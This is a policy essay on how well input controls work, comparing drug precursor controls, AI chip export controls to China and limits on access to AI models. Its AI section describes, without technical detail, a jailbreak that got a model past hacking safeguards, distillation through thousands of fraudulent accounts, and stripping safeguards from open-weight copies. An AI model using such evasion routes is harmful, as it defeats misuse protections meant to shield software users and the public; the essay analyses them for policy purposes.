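Officials were slow to act on Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), but Nvidia did not stop selling to it until June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Sales could have continued for at least five months after the inquiry began. In December 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges accusing the head of a Chinese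 electronics company of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he also says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

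Epoch AI cites a plea deal for only one case on its list, Hao Global, which involved 1,776 H100s, or 0.6 per cent of the alleged total. The estimate would fall sharply if the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations were wrong.

Inspections did not always stop orders from China. One order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. According to news reports, the customer was in China. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

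### Lawful ways around the ban

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that Chinese companies barred from buying advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries. This was generally legal before November 2026, so the smuggling estimates don't include it.

Nobody has published a good measure of how much computing Chinese companies rented. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the new rule. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 140,000 H100s for five years. The figure may include customers who were not Chinese, and it leaves out contracts that the rule did not disrupt. The United States has more control over rented chips than smuggled ones, because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer.

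Nvidia's redesigned chips were another legal source. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, equivalent in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so this comparison understates how well it runs trained AI models.

The three-month H20 ban allows a rough test of displacement. If earlier H20 sales were spread over about 14 months, the ban blocked about $3.9 billion in sales, or 47,000 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times found about $1 billion worth of chips on the black market in those months, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling thus equaled about a quarter of the lost sales in dollars but nearly all of them in computing power, because many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The true displacement share is lower, since some of this smuggling would have happened without the ban.

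Chinese chips replaced some of the US chips that the ban kept out. China's SMIC made many of the AI chips for Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, but TSMC in Taiwan made others, so some of China's apparently domestic supply was foreign. The United States has investigated whether TSMC broke US rules. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that had been developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

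Developers can also make do with fewer chips by training models more efficiently, and a shortage gives them a strong reason to try. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on just 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. But American companies can use the same methods once they are published, so greater efficiency does more to reduce the harm from a shortage than to close the gap between the two countries.

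### What would China have had without the controls?

Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had roughly 1.9 million of them, or 8 to 9 per cent, including smuggled chips. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Even without the controls, China's share would probably have fallen as American companies spent far more on AI, so the table uses three lower shares. The calculations assume that the world total would have been the same without the controls.

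| China's share of world total without controls | China's capacity without controls | Shortfall before smuggling | Part of shortfall filled by smuggling (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 million | 1.0 million | 66% (29% to all of it) |
| 15% | 3.3 million | 2.1 million | 31% (14% to 76%) |
| 20% | 4.4 million | 3.2 million | 21% (9% to 50%) |

The middle row seems the most plausible. On that assumption, smuggling made up about a third of the computing capacity China would otherwise have lacked, and China ended 2025 with 56 per cent of the capacity it would have had without the ban. Counting H20s as replacements raises the displacement share to about 38 per cent. Including rented computing and any Chinese chips that companies bought only because of the ban would raise it further.

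### Did the controls buy time or build up Chinese suppliers?

If China's computing capacity would otherwise have doubled every year, having 56 per cent of that capacity is equivalent to a delay of about ten months. The other two rows give delays of about three and fifteen months. Renting computing abroad would shorten all three delays.

Prices give mixed evidence of a shortage. Smuggled servers could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that they were scarce. But CNAS also cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The shortage may have been worst for the newest chips, while older ones went unused.

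The opposing view is that the controls helped Chinese chip makers by removing their strongest competitor, Nvidia. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026), an article on an investment site, argues this about Huawei and Cambricon. The argument is reasonable because a chip maker needs large customers to pay for better designs and software, and Chinese AI companies had mostly preferred Nvidia.

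China's own import limits support part of this view. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, AsiaOne reports. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so these chips had roughly as much computing power as all those smuggled through 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. China was turning down lawful chips to reduce its dependence on American technology.

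That doesn't show that the American controls caused China's policy. China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, and might eventually have restricted imports even without the controls. But the controls probably strengthened the case for restricting imports, since it is risky to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

The evidence that the controls reduced China's computing capacity through 2025 is stronger than the evidence that they sped up Chinese chip making, though both effects could be real. Chip orders from the ten companies approved to buy H200s would help show whether the second effect occurred. If those companies bought fewer Chinese chips once they could get H200s, the ban had probably been protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition.

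## Under what conditions do controls on inputs hold?

Controls on inputs have lasted longest where few suppliers made the input, nearly all the producing countries cooperated, and demand faded before new suppliers appeared. Concentrated supply makes an input easier to cut off, but how long the effect lasts depends more on how quickly another source can replace the lost volume and how much users still want the product.

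### Fourteen successes out of 37

Among the 37 interventions that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, the success rate was higher for measures aimed further up the supply chain.

| Type of intervention | Effective | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale rules | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Retail rules | 7 | 25 | 28% |
| Company closures | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Chance could explain the gap between wholesale and retail rules. If both were equally likely to work, wholesale rules would still lead by at least this much about one time in five. Two closures are too few to give a meaningful rate. The authorities also chose those companies because they suspected them of supplying traffickers, so the closures were unlikely to target a chemical that nobody used.

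The wholesale and retail groups also overlap. Only five of the 14 successes (four American state measures and one Australian rule) were purely limits on shops or their customers. The other two retail successes were probably the US federal rules of 1995 and 1997, which the review describes as covering both wholesale and retail sales. Counting those two as wholesale changes the success rates to 7 of 12 for wholesale and 5 of 23 for retail.

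A bigger problem is that a control can count as a success if it improves just one outcome. The four American state measures reduced the number of laboratories police found, but not the price of methamphetamine or any measure of its use. If success means that less of the drug reached users or fewer of them came to harm, only the Australian rule still qualifies, and treatment admissions fell by fewer than two a month after it. The review also applies its standard unevenly. The 1992 and 1995 rules on cocaine chemicals each improved one outcome, yet neither is among the 14.

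The studies also cover a narrow part of the problem. Twenty of the 26 are American, 23 deal with methamphetamine and none deals with fentanyl. The newest intervention they cover dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. None of the studies covers enforcement in detail, so some of the rules that failed may not have been enforced.

A government therefore can't use the count to estimate how likely its next rule is to work, but the reasons for failure are more useful. Giommoni and colleagues found that unsuccessful rules covered chemicals producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left traffickers free to buy elsewhere. In each case, the people who supplied most of the market could still get the chemicals they needed.

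### Three places where supply can be concentrated

The leading explanation for why some controls work is supply concentration, the degree to which an input comes from a few producers or distributors. Suppose each country that makes a chemical has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to restrict exports, and each decides independently. The chance that they all agree is about 59 per cent with five countries (0.9⁵) but about 0.5 per cent with 50. A single country that refuses can undo the control if its factories have spare capacity.

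Correctional News reports that only nine factories worldwide made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, all in Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China. In the 18 months to the end of 1995, the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to traffickers. That was several times what the DEA took from American companies in the 1995 closures, so pressure on foreign suppliers probably contributed more to that year's shortage than the closures alone would suggest.

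Distribution can be concentrated even when production is not. After 1984 Iraq got all its thiodiglycol from one Dutch trader, who bought it from manufacturers in the United States and Japan. Stopping him would have interrupted the supply, but officials first had to know that he was the only supplier. A distributor is easier to replace than a factory, since a newcomer needs contacts and a warehouse, not a chemical plant. Closing a distributor should therefore have a large but brief effect unless the manufacturers also become more careful.

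Know-how is harder to control directly, but it can be very slow to acquire. Aum Shinrikyo had money and chemicals, yet its sarin plant never worked properly. Mexican producers needed about five years to learn to make strong methamphetamine from P2P, and no government could take that knowledge back once they had it. A shortage also gives producers a reason to learn, so a control that depends on scarce know-how tends to weaken over time, as Mexico's did.

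### The next-best source

Concentration matters because it determines what else a producer can buy. In a simple model, a producer always uses the cheapest source available:

new cost = the lower of (old cost + cost added by the control) and (cost of the next-best source)

A hypothetical illegal laboratory can buy a chemical from a wholesaler for $50 a kilogram or from a smuggler for $200. An unlisted substitute costs $350 for the equivalent amount.

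| Control | Cheapest remaining source | Cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wholesaler | $50 | – |
| Checks that add $80 to the cost of buying from the wholesaler | Wholesaler | $130 | $80 |
| Complete ban on wholesale sales | Smuggler | $200 | $150 |
| Ban, and police stop the smuggler | Substitute | $350 | $300 |

If a laboratory can buy a chemical from a smuggler for $150 more than a wholesaler charges, policing the wholesaler can't raise the laboratory's costs by more than $150, however strict the policing is. American limits on cold medicine were constrained in a similar way, because Mexican imports were the next-best source.

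In the model, a rule can also be useless at first and valuable later. Listing the substitute while the wholesaler is still selling changes nothing, so an evaluator would judge the rule a failure. Once the wholesaler and the smuggler are out of business, the same listing removes the laboratory's last source. The 2005 American rule on acetic anhydride mixtures may be an example. This is a fair defence of some of the 23 ineffective rules, but it could be used to excuse any failed rule unless someone can show that producers would have turned to the product next.

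Chemicals make up so little of a drug's street price that a jump like California's in 1995 must come from a shortage, not from more expensive chemicals. The capacity of the next-best chemical source therefore matters as well as its cost. Suppose drug users halve their purchases only when the price quadruples. If other chemical suppliers can at first provide only half the old volume, the drug's price will quadruple even if those suppliers charge very little more. The price falls back as the suppliers expand, so a control's effect lasts about as long as that expansion takes. This could be weeks for a smuggler with a full warehouse and years for someone who has to build a factory or learn new chemistry.

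Giommoni and colleagues give a similar reason for the longer effects reported for heroin and cocaine. Producers of these drugs are more tied to one place and have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine producers, who can change chemicals and move their laboratories. This is plausible, but the evidence that the rule caused the result is weakest for heroin and cocaine. The explanation also doesn't fit fentanyl, which can be made almost anywhere but whose decline has lasted more than two years.

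### Methaqualone

The most complete success is the American campaign against methaqualone, a sleeping pill sold from 1965 as Quaalude. Methaqualone was a finished drug rather than a precursor, but it was an input for traffickers, who bought it as bulk powder and pressed it into counterfeit tablets.

Controls inside the United States came first. According to Points' *Quaalude*, an article on a drug-history website, the DEA began lowering the production quota after 1973, and illegal supply shifted to thefts and to doctors who sold prescriptions. Use rose sharply in the late 1970s. DEA's *History 1980-1985* (2021) reports that by the early 1980s an estimated 85 per cent of abused tablets were counterfeits from overseas. A lower American quota could therefore no longer do much to reduce supply.

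The DEA then targeted the factories. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson*, a companion to a television documentary, describes how Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, visited the countries that made methaqualone powder, including West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China, and persuaded their governments to stop the trade. Five source countries tightened their export controls. By 1984 the United Nations reported that only two countries still made the drug, and Haislip said the Colombian traffickers who had been buying the powder gave up.

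Governments had little reason to protect these factories. The DEA estimated in 1981 that 80 to 90 per cent of world production went to the illegal trade, and doctors were already prescribing other sleeping pills because of methaqualone's bad reputation. Closing the factories therefore did patients little harm. Cold medicine was much harder to restrict, because millions of people used it and its manufacturers lobbied to keep it on sale.

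Mentions of methaqualone in American emergency departments fell by 83 per cent between 1980 and 1985. The 38 indictments over "stress clinics" that existed only to prescribe the drug contributed to the decline, as did the end of American production in the early 1980s. But if 85 per cent of the tablets came from abroad, eliminating the domestic supply would have removed only about 15 per cent of the market, so most of the decline must have come from the loss of foreign powder or from falling demand.

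#### Did users switch to other drugs?

If users had switched to other drugs, use of the closest substitutes should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly. The table shows the share of American high-school seniors who said they had used each drug in the past year.

| Drug | 1981 | 1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone | 7.6% | 2.8% | −63% |
| Barbiturates | 6.6% | 4.6% | −30% |
| Tranquillisers | 8.0% | 6.1% | −24% |
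| Cocaine | 12.4% | 13.1% | +6% |

Barbiturates, an older family of sedatives, were the drugs most similar to methaqualone. Their use had been falling by about 8 per cent a year since 1975 and fell by about 9 per cent a year after 1981, so there is no sign that methaqualone users moved to them. The small rise in cocaine use is unlikely to be displacement, because cocaine is a stimulant and was already popular. These figures leave out adults and teenagers who had left school, who may have behaved differently.

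Changing fashion may help explain why Quaalude never came back, but it can't explain why the decline began when it did. Points notes that the drug appeared when the baby boomers were young and disappeared as they grew up, but each year's seniors were a new group, and their use was still rising in 1981. A shortage that lasts several years also keeps several groups of teenagers from ever starting, which reduces demand even if supply later recovers.

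#### Production elsewhere

Methaqualone is still common in South Africa, where people call it Mandrax. The Institute for Security Studies' *What will it take for South Africa to outsmart Mandrax traffickers?* reports that it is the country's fourth most widely used illegal drug. Most of it comes from India and China, and some from secret local laboratories. ENACT (2020), a project on organised crime in Africa, adds that traffickers get the precursors mainly from India.

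The quantities are large. Police seized 3.9 tonnes in one raid in 2020, and officers found more than 700 kilograms in a truck at the Zimbabwean border in May 2026. At half a gram a dose, the 2020 seizure would have made 7.8 million doses. For comparison, the DEA estimated that 20 million tablets were on American streets in 1980.

The campaign ended the American market but not the world market. It is unclear whether the closures of the 1980s pushed production towards South Africa, because showing that would require figures on South African use before and after them. The country may always have had its own suppliers, whom the campaign didn't reach.

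In Mauritius, tough laws and disrupted shipping routes curbed Mandrax in the late 1980s, and heroin then quickly took hold, according to the Institute for Security Studies. This sequence suggests displacement from one drug to another, but heroin could have spread anyway.

American dealers could probably have restarted methaqualone production. NBC Bay Area's *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case* describes a ring that charged wealthy customers up to $35 a dose, and a California laboratory where the DEA found three kilograms of the drug. The article says methaqualone is harder to make than methamphetamine, while the Institute for Security Studies calls the process relatively simple. The South African laboratories show that criminals can make it. The American market has most likely stayed tiny because few people there still want the drug.

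#### Would the same approach have stopped methamphetamine?

Frontline reports that experts believe the methamphetamine epidemic would probably never have happened if the DEA had been able to use the same strategy against it. Ephedrine production was concentrated enough for the DEA to try. But producers could also make methamphetamine from P2P. Motorcycle gangs had done so until the United States restricted that chemical in 1980, and Mexican producers went back to it when they lost pseudoephedrine. Their early P2P product would have been weaker. Tighter control of nine factories in the 1980s might therefore have delayed the epidemic by years, but it probably would not have prevented it altogether.

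### Two cases that strain the theory

Concentrated production may not be the main condition for controls to hold, because controls on fentanyl precursors seem to have worked without it. Many Chinese companies can make these chemicals, yet fentanyl became weaker and scarcer from 2023. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) calls the shortage "likely linked" to tighter Chinese controls, a stronger claim than the study itself makes (*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*).

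The theory could still hold if the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. Hundreds of firms under one government may be easier to control than nine factories in four countries, if that government is willing to act and able to enforce its rules. The theory could also hold if only a few brokers sold to the Mexican organisations, because distribution would then have been concentrated even though production was not. Chinese prosecution records or the organisations' purchase records could test both ideas. If neither is right, something other than precursor control probably caused most of the shortage.

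Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC makes them, so production is highly concentrated. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity by the end of 2025.

Concentrated production gives a government control over only the first sale. After that, chips pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies in dozens of countries, and any of them can sell to a smuggler. Chips are also durable, so a small leak builds into a large stock. A laboratory that smuggles in 100 kilograms of a chemical each year has 100 kilograms a year to use, but a company that smuggles in 100 chips a year, each of which works for five years, ends up with 500 working chips.

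The next-best-source model fits this case fairly well. Smuggled servers have sold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company that can find them gets between half and two thirds as many for its money. The extra cost is real, but higher penalties for Nvidia or its direct customers won't increase it much while smugglers can buy further down the supply chain.

The few companies that supply advanced AI chips can't stop resale, but the concentration of supply among them has done more to prevent substitution, and is the reason China has no equal product of its own. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. David Feith cites this estimate in a Hudson Institute text that argues for American dominance in AI. It covers only one Chinese company,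 but even if the true figure for China is several times higher, Chinese factories can't yet replace what the controls keep out.

### Comparing the cases

The table below shows both long and short effects where production was concentrated, so concentration alone can't be enough to make an effect last. Demand better distinguishes the long effects from the short ones. Where demand was growing, suppliers had a reason to rebuild, and the effect was short or partial. But this pattern is partly circular, because a long shortage can reduce demand.

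Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters by itself. The causes of the lasting effects on cocaine and fentanyl are also disputed, so methaqualone is the only case with both a lasting effect and a well-documented cause.

| Case | Concentration | Substitutes for the input | Demand | Countries covered | Duration of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone, 1980s | High: few factories | Secret production, little used in the US | Rose until 1981, then collapsed | Nearly all producers | More than 40 years in the US |
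| Bulk ephedrine, 1995 | High: nine factories, few distributors | Other suppliers, later P2P | Growing | US, with help from several exporters | About 18 months |
| Cold medicine, 2004–2006 | Low: thousands of shops | Mexican imports | Steady | US | None on use; laboratories rebounded after 2007 |
| Mexican pseudoephedrine, 2005–2008 | High in distribution: one large company | P2P | Disputed | Mexico | One to several years |
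| Sodium permanganate for cocaine, 2006 | Unclear | Foreign permanganate | Possibly falling | US, with wider UN controls | At least eight years, cause disputed |
| Fentanyl precursors, 2023 | Low among firms, but mostly one country | Other chemicals and countries | Shrinking | Mainly China | More than two years, cause disputed |
| Thiodiglycol for Iraq, 1984 | High in distribution: one trader | Manufacturers in other countries | Growing, in wartime | Several Western countries | Up to a year |
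| AI chips for China, 2022 | Very high in production, low in resale | Weaker Chinese chips, rented computing | Growing fast | US rules applied abroad | Partial, through at least 2025 |

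## What does this record predict for limits on who may use AI models?

An AI access control is a limit on who may use an AI model or some of its abilities. The record for chemicals and chips suggests that such limits will delay access to a dangerous ability for some months, until people can download a model that has it, and will do little after that. The delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because AI companies can monitor how customers use their models and nobody can recall a published model.

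### The limits now in use

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to sell openly. It let about 50 organisations use the model to find flaws in important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It added about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Since June, Anthropic has offered its strongest model in two versions. Any customer can buy Fable, which has safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, while only vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the safeguards flag a question, a weaker model answers it. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes through which security teams and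 life scientists can apply for more access.

A third arrangement gives customers the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return results such as a suggested repair for a flaw. Customers cannot ask for anything else.

OpenAI relies more on verifying users' identity than Anthropic does. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams a more permissive model once they passed verification checks. OpenAI still blocks these users from stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems, and since June it has required some of them to protect their accounts better against theft. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application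 page for OpenAI's current programme, asks for identification and a professional reason, but acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Some limits apply to whole countries. Anthropic restricts access by region, and China is among the places it does not serve.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to the models, including that of its foreign employees. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

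According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration.

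Anthropic clearly stood to gain from that result. But if it is right, attackers could get everything the order denied them elsewhere, while very many lawful users were cut off. Some of the drug rules failed in the same way, by covering chemicals that producers didn't need. The order may have had one benefit, since Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

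### Fake accounts and copied answers

The best-documented evasion involves rival AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies often do this lawfully with their own models.

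Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone. As with the group buying of cold tablets, the buyers can be detected only by the pattern across accounts. The campaigns also varied greatly in size. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, a secondary source, attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It adds that resellers sold access to customers in China.

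These figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of the accused companies, and include only what it detected. Nobody knows how much it missed, which is also true of chip smuggling.

In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days, three in June and 15 in July, when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. A laboratory could have collected a lot of answers in that time, but it could hardly have built most of a large model from them.

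Distillation through a false account involves both evasion and substitution. Opening the account is evasion, but a new model trained on the original model's outputs is a substitute, and its owner no longer needs the account. Chemical controls have no real equivalent, because a trafficker can't use smuggled ephedrine to make more ephedrine.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, and run the model without the developer's permission. No company can check who is using it, which makes it the most important substitute for a restricted model.

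The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures the delay by matching a new open-weight model with a closed one that performs about as well and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results from a separate index of hacking ability, and Epoch AI also tracks general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests, eight of which are private.

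| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best models | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

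The lag is longer on private tests than on public ones, and the longer figure is probably closer to the truth because developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen. The hacking figures don't show a clear trend, since the shortest lag and the latest one come from different sets of tests.

All of these figures also understate how long a particular ability stays unavailable in open models, because they are measured from the newest closed model that an open one can match. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August and was about as capable as closed models from January or February. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and in mid-October GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. By that measure, Mythos Preview had gone at least six months without an open equivalent. AISI warns that its earlier results do not predict whether open models will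 make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

A large gap remained on simulated attacks too. When British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 "significantly below" the newest models. But the testers judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The lag may therefore already be over for small firms with old software.

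### Where models differ from chemicals

Only a handful of companies make the leading models, so supply looks as concentrated as ephedrine production was in the 1990s. But once a good enough model is available for download, people can copy it as often as they like, whereas a new source of a chemical may take months to expand. Running a copy takes only a little computing power. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable.

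A limit on a model should therefore lose its effect more abruptly than a limit on a chemical. In California, harm returned gradually over the 18 months after the 1995 closures. A restriction on a model may work well until an equally capable model can be downloaded, and then no longer stop anyone who can run the downloaded one.

On the other hand, an AI company can set new limits with its next model. Ephedrine was the same chemical in 1997 as in 1989, but the leading AI models improve every few months. Their developers can restrict each new ability for as long as they stay ahead, although older abilities become available to everyone.

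Restricting access to a model by mistake is easier to correct than publishing its weights by mistake. Anthropic restored access to Fable within a day of the June order's end. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights. Z.ai delayed publication by about two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and at first limited the most sensitive functions to verified users, according to KrASIA. These measures help only until someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy, which AISI says is often easy.

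AI controls have their greatest advantage over chemical controls in monitoring. Few chemical buyers are visited even once after a sale, whereas a company that hosts a model on its own computers can examine every request and close an account at once. The customer can then no longer use the model, but keeps the answers it has already given. Monitoring is less effective at establishing a user's purpose, because a defender and an attacker may use the same words to ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of software.

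Models also supply know-how, which Aum Shinrikyo lacked when it tried to make sarin. If an AI model could have provided it, a limit on the model might have mattered more than a limit on the chemicals.

#### Rare attacks

The largest difference is in demand. Millions of people buy illegal drugs every week, so suppliers who lose one source have a strong reason to find another, and researchers can measure the effects in thousands of hospital admissions. Ordinary cybercrime is also a business with regular income, so the drug record is probably a fair guide to how it will respond to limits on AI access.

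Attempts to kill large numbers of people are rare, and average effects from drug markets may not carry over to them. If an average of two attempts a year would occur without any limit, about one year in seven would pass with none by chance. A single quiet or bad year after a new restriction therefore wouldn't prove whether it worked. One attacker who gets through can also cause more harm than all the attackers who were stopped would have.

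Attackers can evade access limits even if there are too few of them to support a smuggling trade. They can buy from resellers who already get plenty of business from ordinary programmers in countries without lawful access.

### Five predictions

A limit on a particular ability will lose most of its effect within about a year of the first model that has it. The measured lags are four to ten months, and the next-best source limits what any control can achieve. For Mythos Preview, the year ends in April 2027. The prediction is wrong if no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview in AISI's tests by then. It is also wrong if one does and attackers still break into restricted accounts, since that would mean the open model was not a real substitute.

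Banning a country from using AI models will reduce use there without ending it. Smuggling probably supplied about a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, and other routes replaced up to half of the banned goods that Russia lost. Access to a hosted model should be easier to resell than physical goods because there is nothing to ship, although the company can cut off any account it identifies. Account closures, like drug seizures, would be a poor test of whether the controls work. A confidential survey of programmers in China would be better. If hardly any of them used American models, the bans would be working much better than the record suggests.

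Approved-user programmes will leak through a few large breaches rather than many small ones. One trader supplied all of Iraq's thiodiglycol after 1984, two alleged schemes account for nearly 90 per cent of the reported chip diversions, and MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges Anthropic reported. Identity checks can stop a stranger, but they are much less effective against a front company with a plausible business or a dishonest employee at an approved company. This prediction would be wrong if AI companies' incident reports showed that most misuse of the restricted versions came from scattered individuals who had each lied on an application.

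Open-weight models will lag furthest in the abilities that leading companies block. A rival can copy only the answers it receives, and Fable passes many questions about hacking to a weaker model. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far on hacking. Epoch AI's figures also show a longer lag in hacking (six to seven months) than in general ability (four months), though the dates and tests differ. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. Another year of results like CAISI's would show that the prediction is wrong.

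The last prediction is that safeguards will outlast their usefulness. American shops still keep cold tablets behind the counter, although Mexican imports have replaced most of the methamphetamine that small laboratories made. AI companies will also have a reason to keep outdated safeguards, because the public will blame them for an attack but will never hear about the time lawful users lose.

There is already some evidence against this prediction. Anthropic went from restricting Mythos Preview to selling a safeguarded version of the next model in under three months, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. It later changed Fable's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. Unlike the DEA, companies compete for customers, which gives them a reason to loosen limits. One way to test the prediction is to watch which model answers the security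 questions that Fable's safeguards flag. It was Opus 4.8 in June and still is with Fable 5.2. That limit isn't yet excessive, because the best open-weight models are probably still weaker than Opus 4.8 at hacking. If they overtake it, the prediction will look right if Anthropic keeps using Opus 4.8 for these questions for another year, and wrong if it switches to a more capable model within a few months.

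### What a delay is worth

A rough formula for the benefit of a limit is:

protection gained = substitute lag × attempts per year × share of attackers with no alternative

Suppose a new model has a hacking ability that 20 groups a year would try to use for serious attacks. An open-weight equivalent arrives six months later, and 40 per cent of the groups have no other way to get the ability in the meantime. The limit blocks 0.5 × 20 × 0.4 = 4 attempts. The table shows the result for other lags and shares, at 20 attempts a year.

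| Lag | 20% have no alternative | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 months | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Researchers measure the lag fairly well, but nobody has measured the share of attackers who have no alternative, such as a false account, another company's model or their own skill. If Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, then everyone had an alternative for that ability, and the June order gave no protection there.

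A rival company can also shorten the lag. Two weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed it on important tests. OpenAI vets users too, so this helps only attackers who can pass OpenAI's checks but not Anthropic's. Still, the lag for everyone depends on the least careful supplier.

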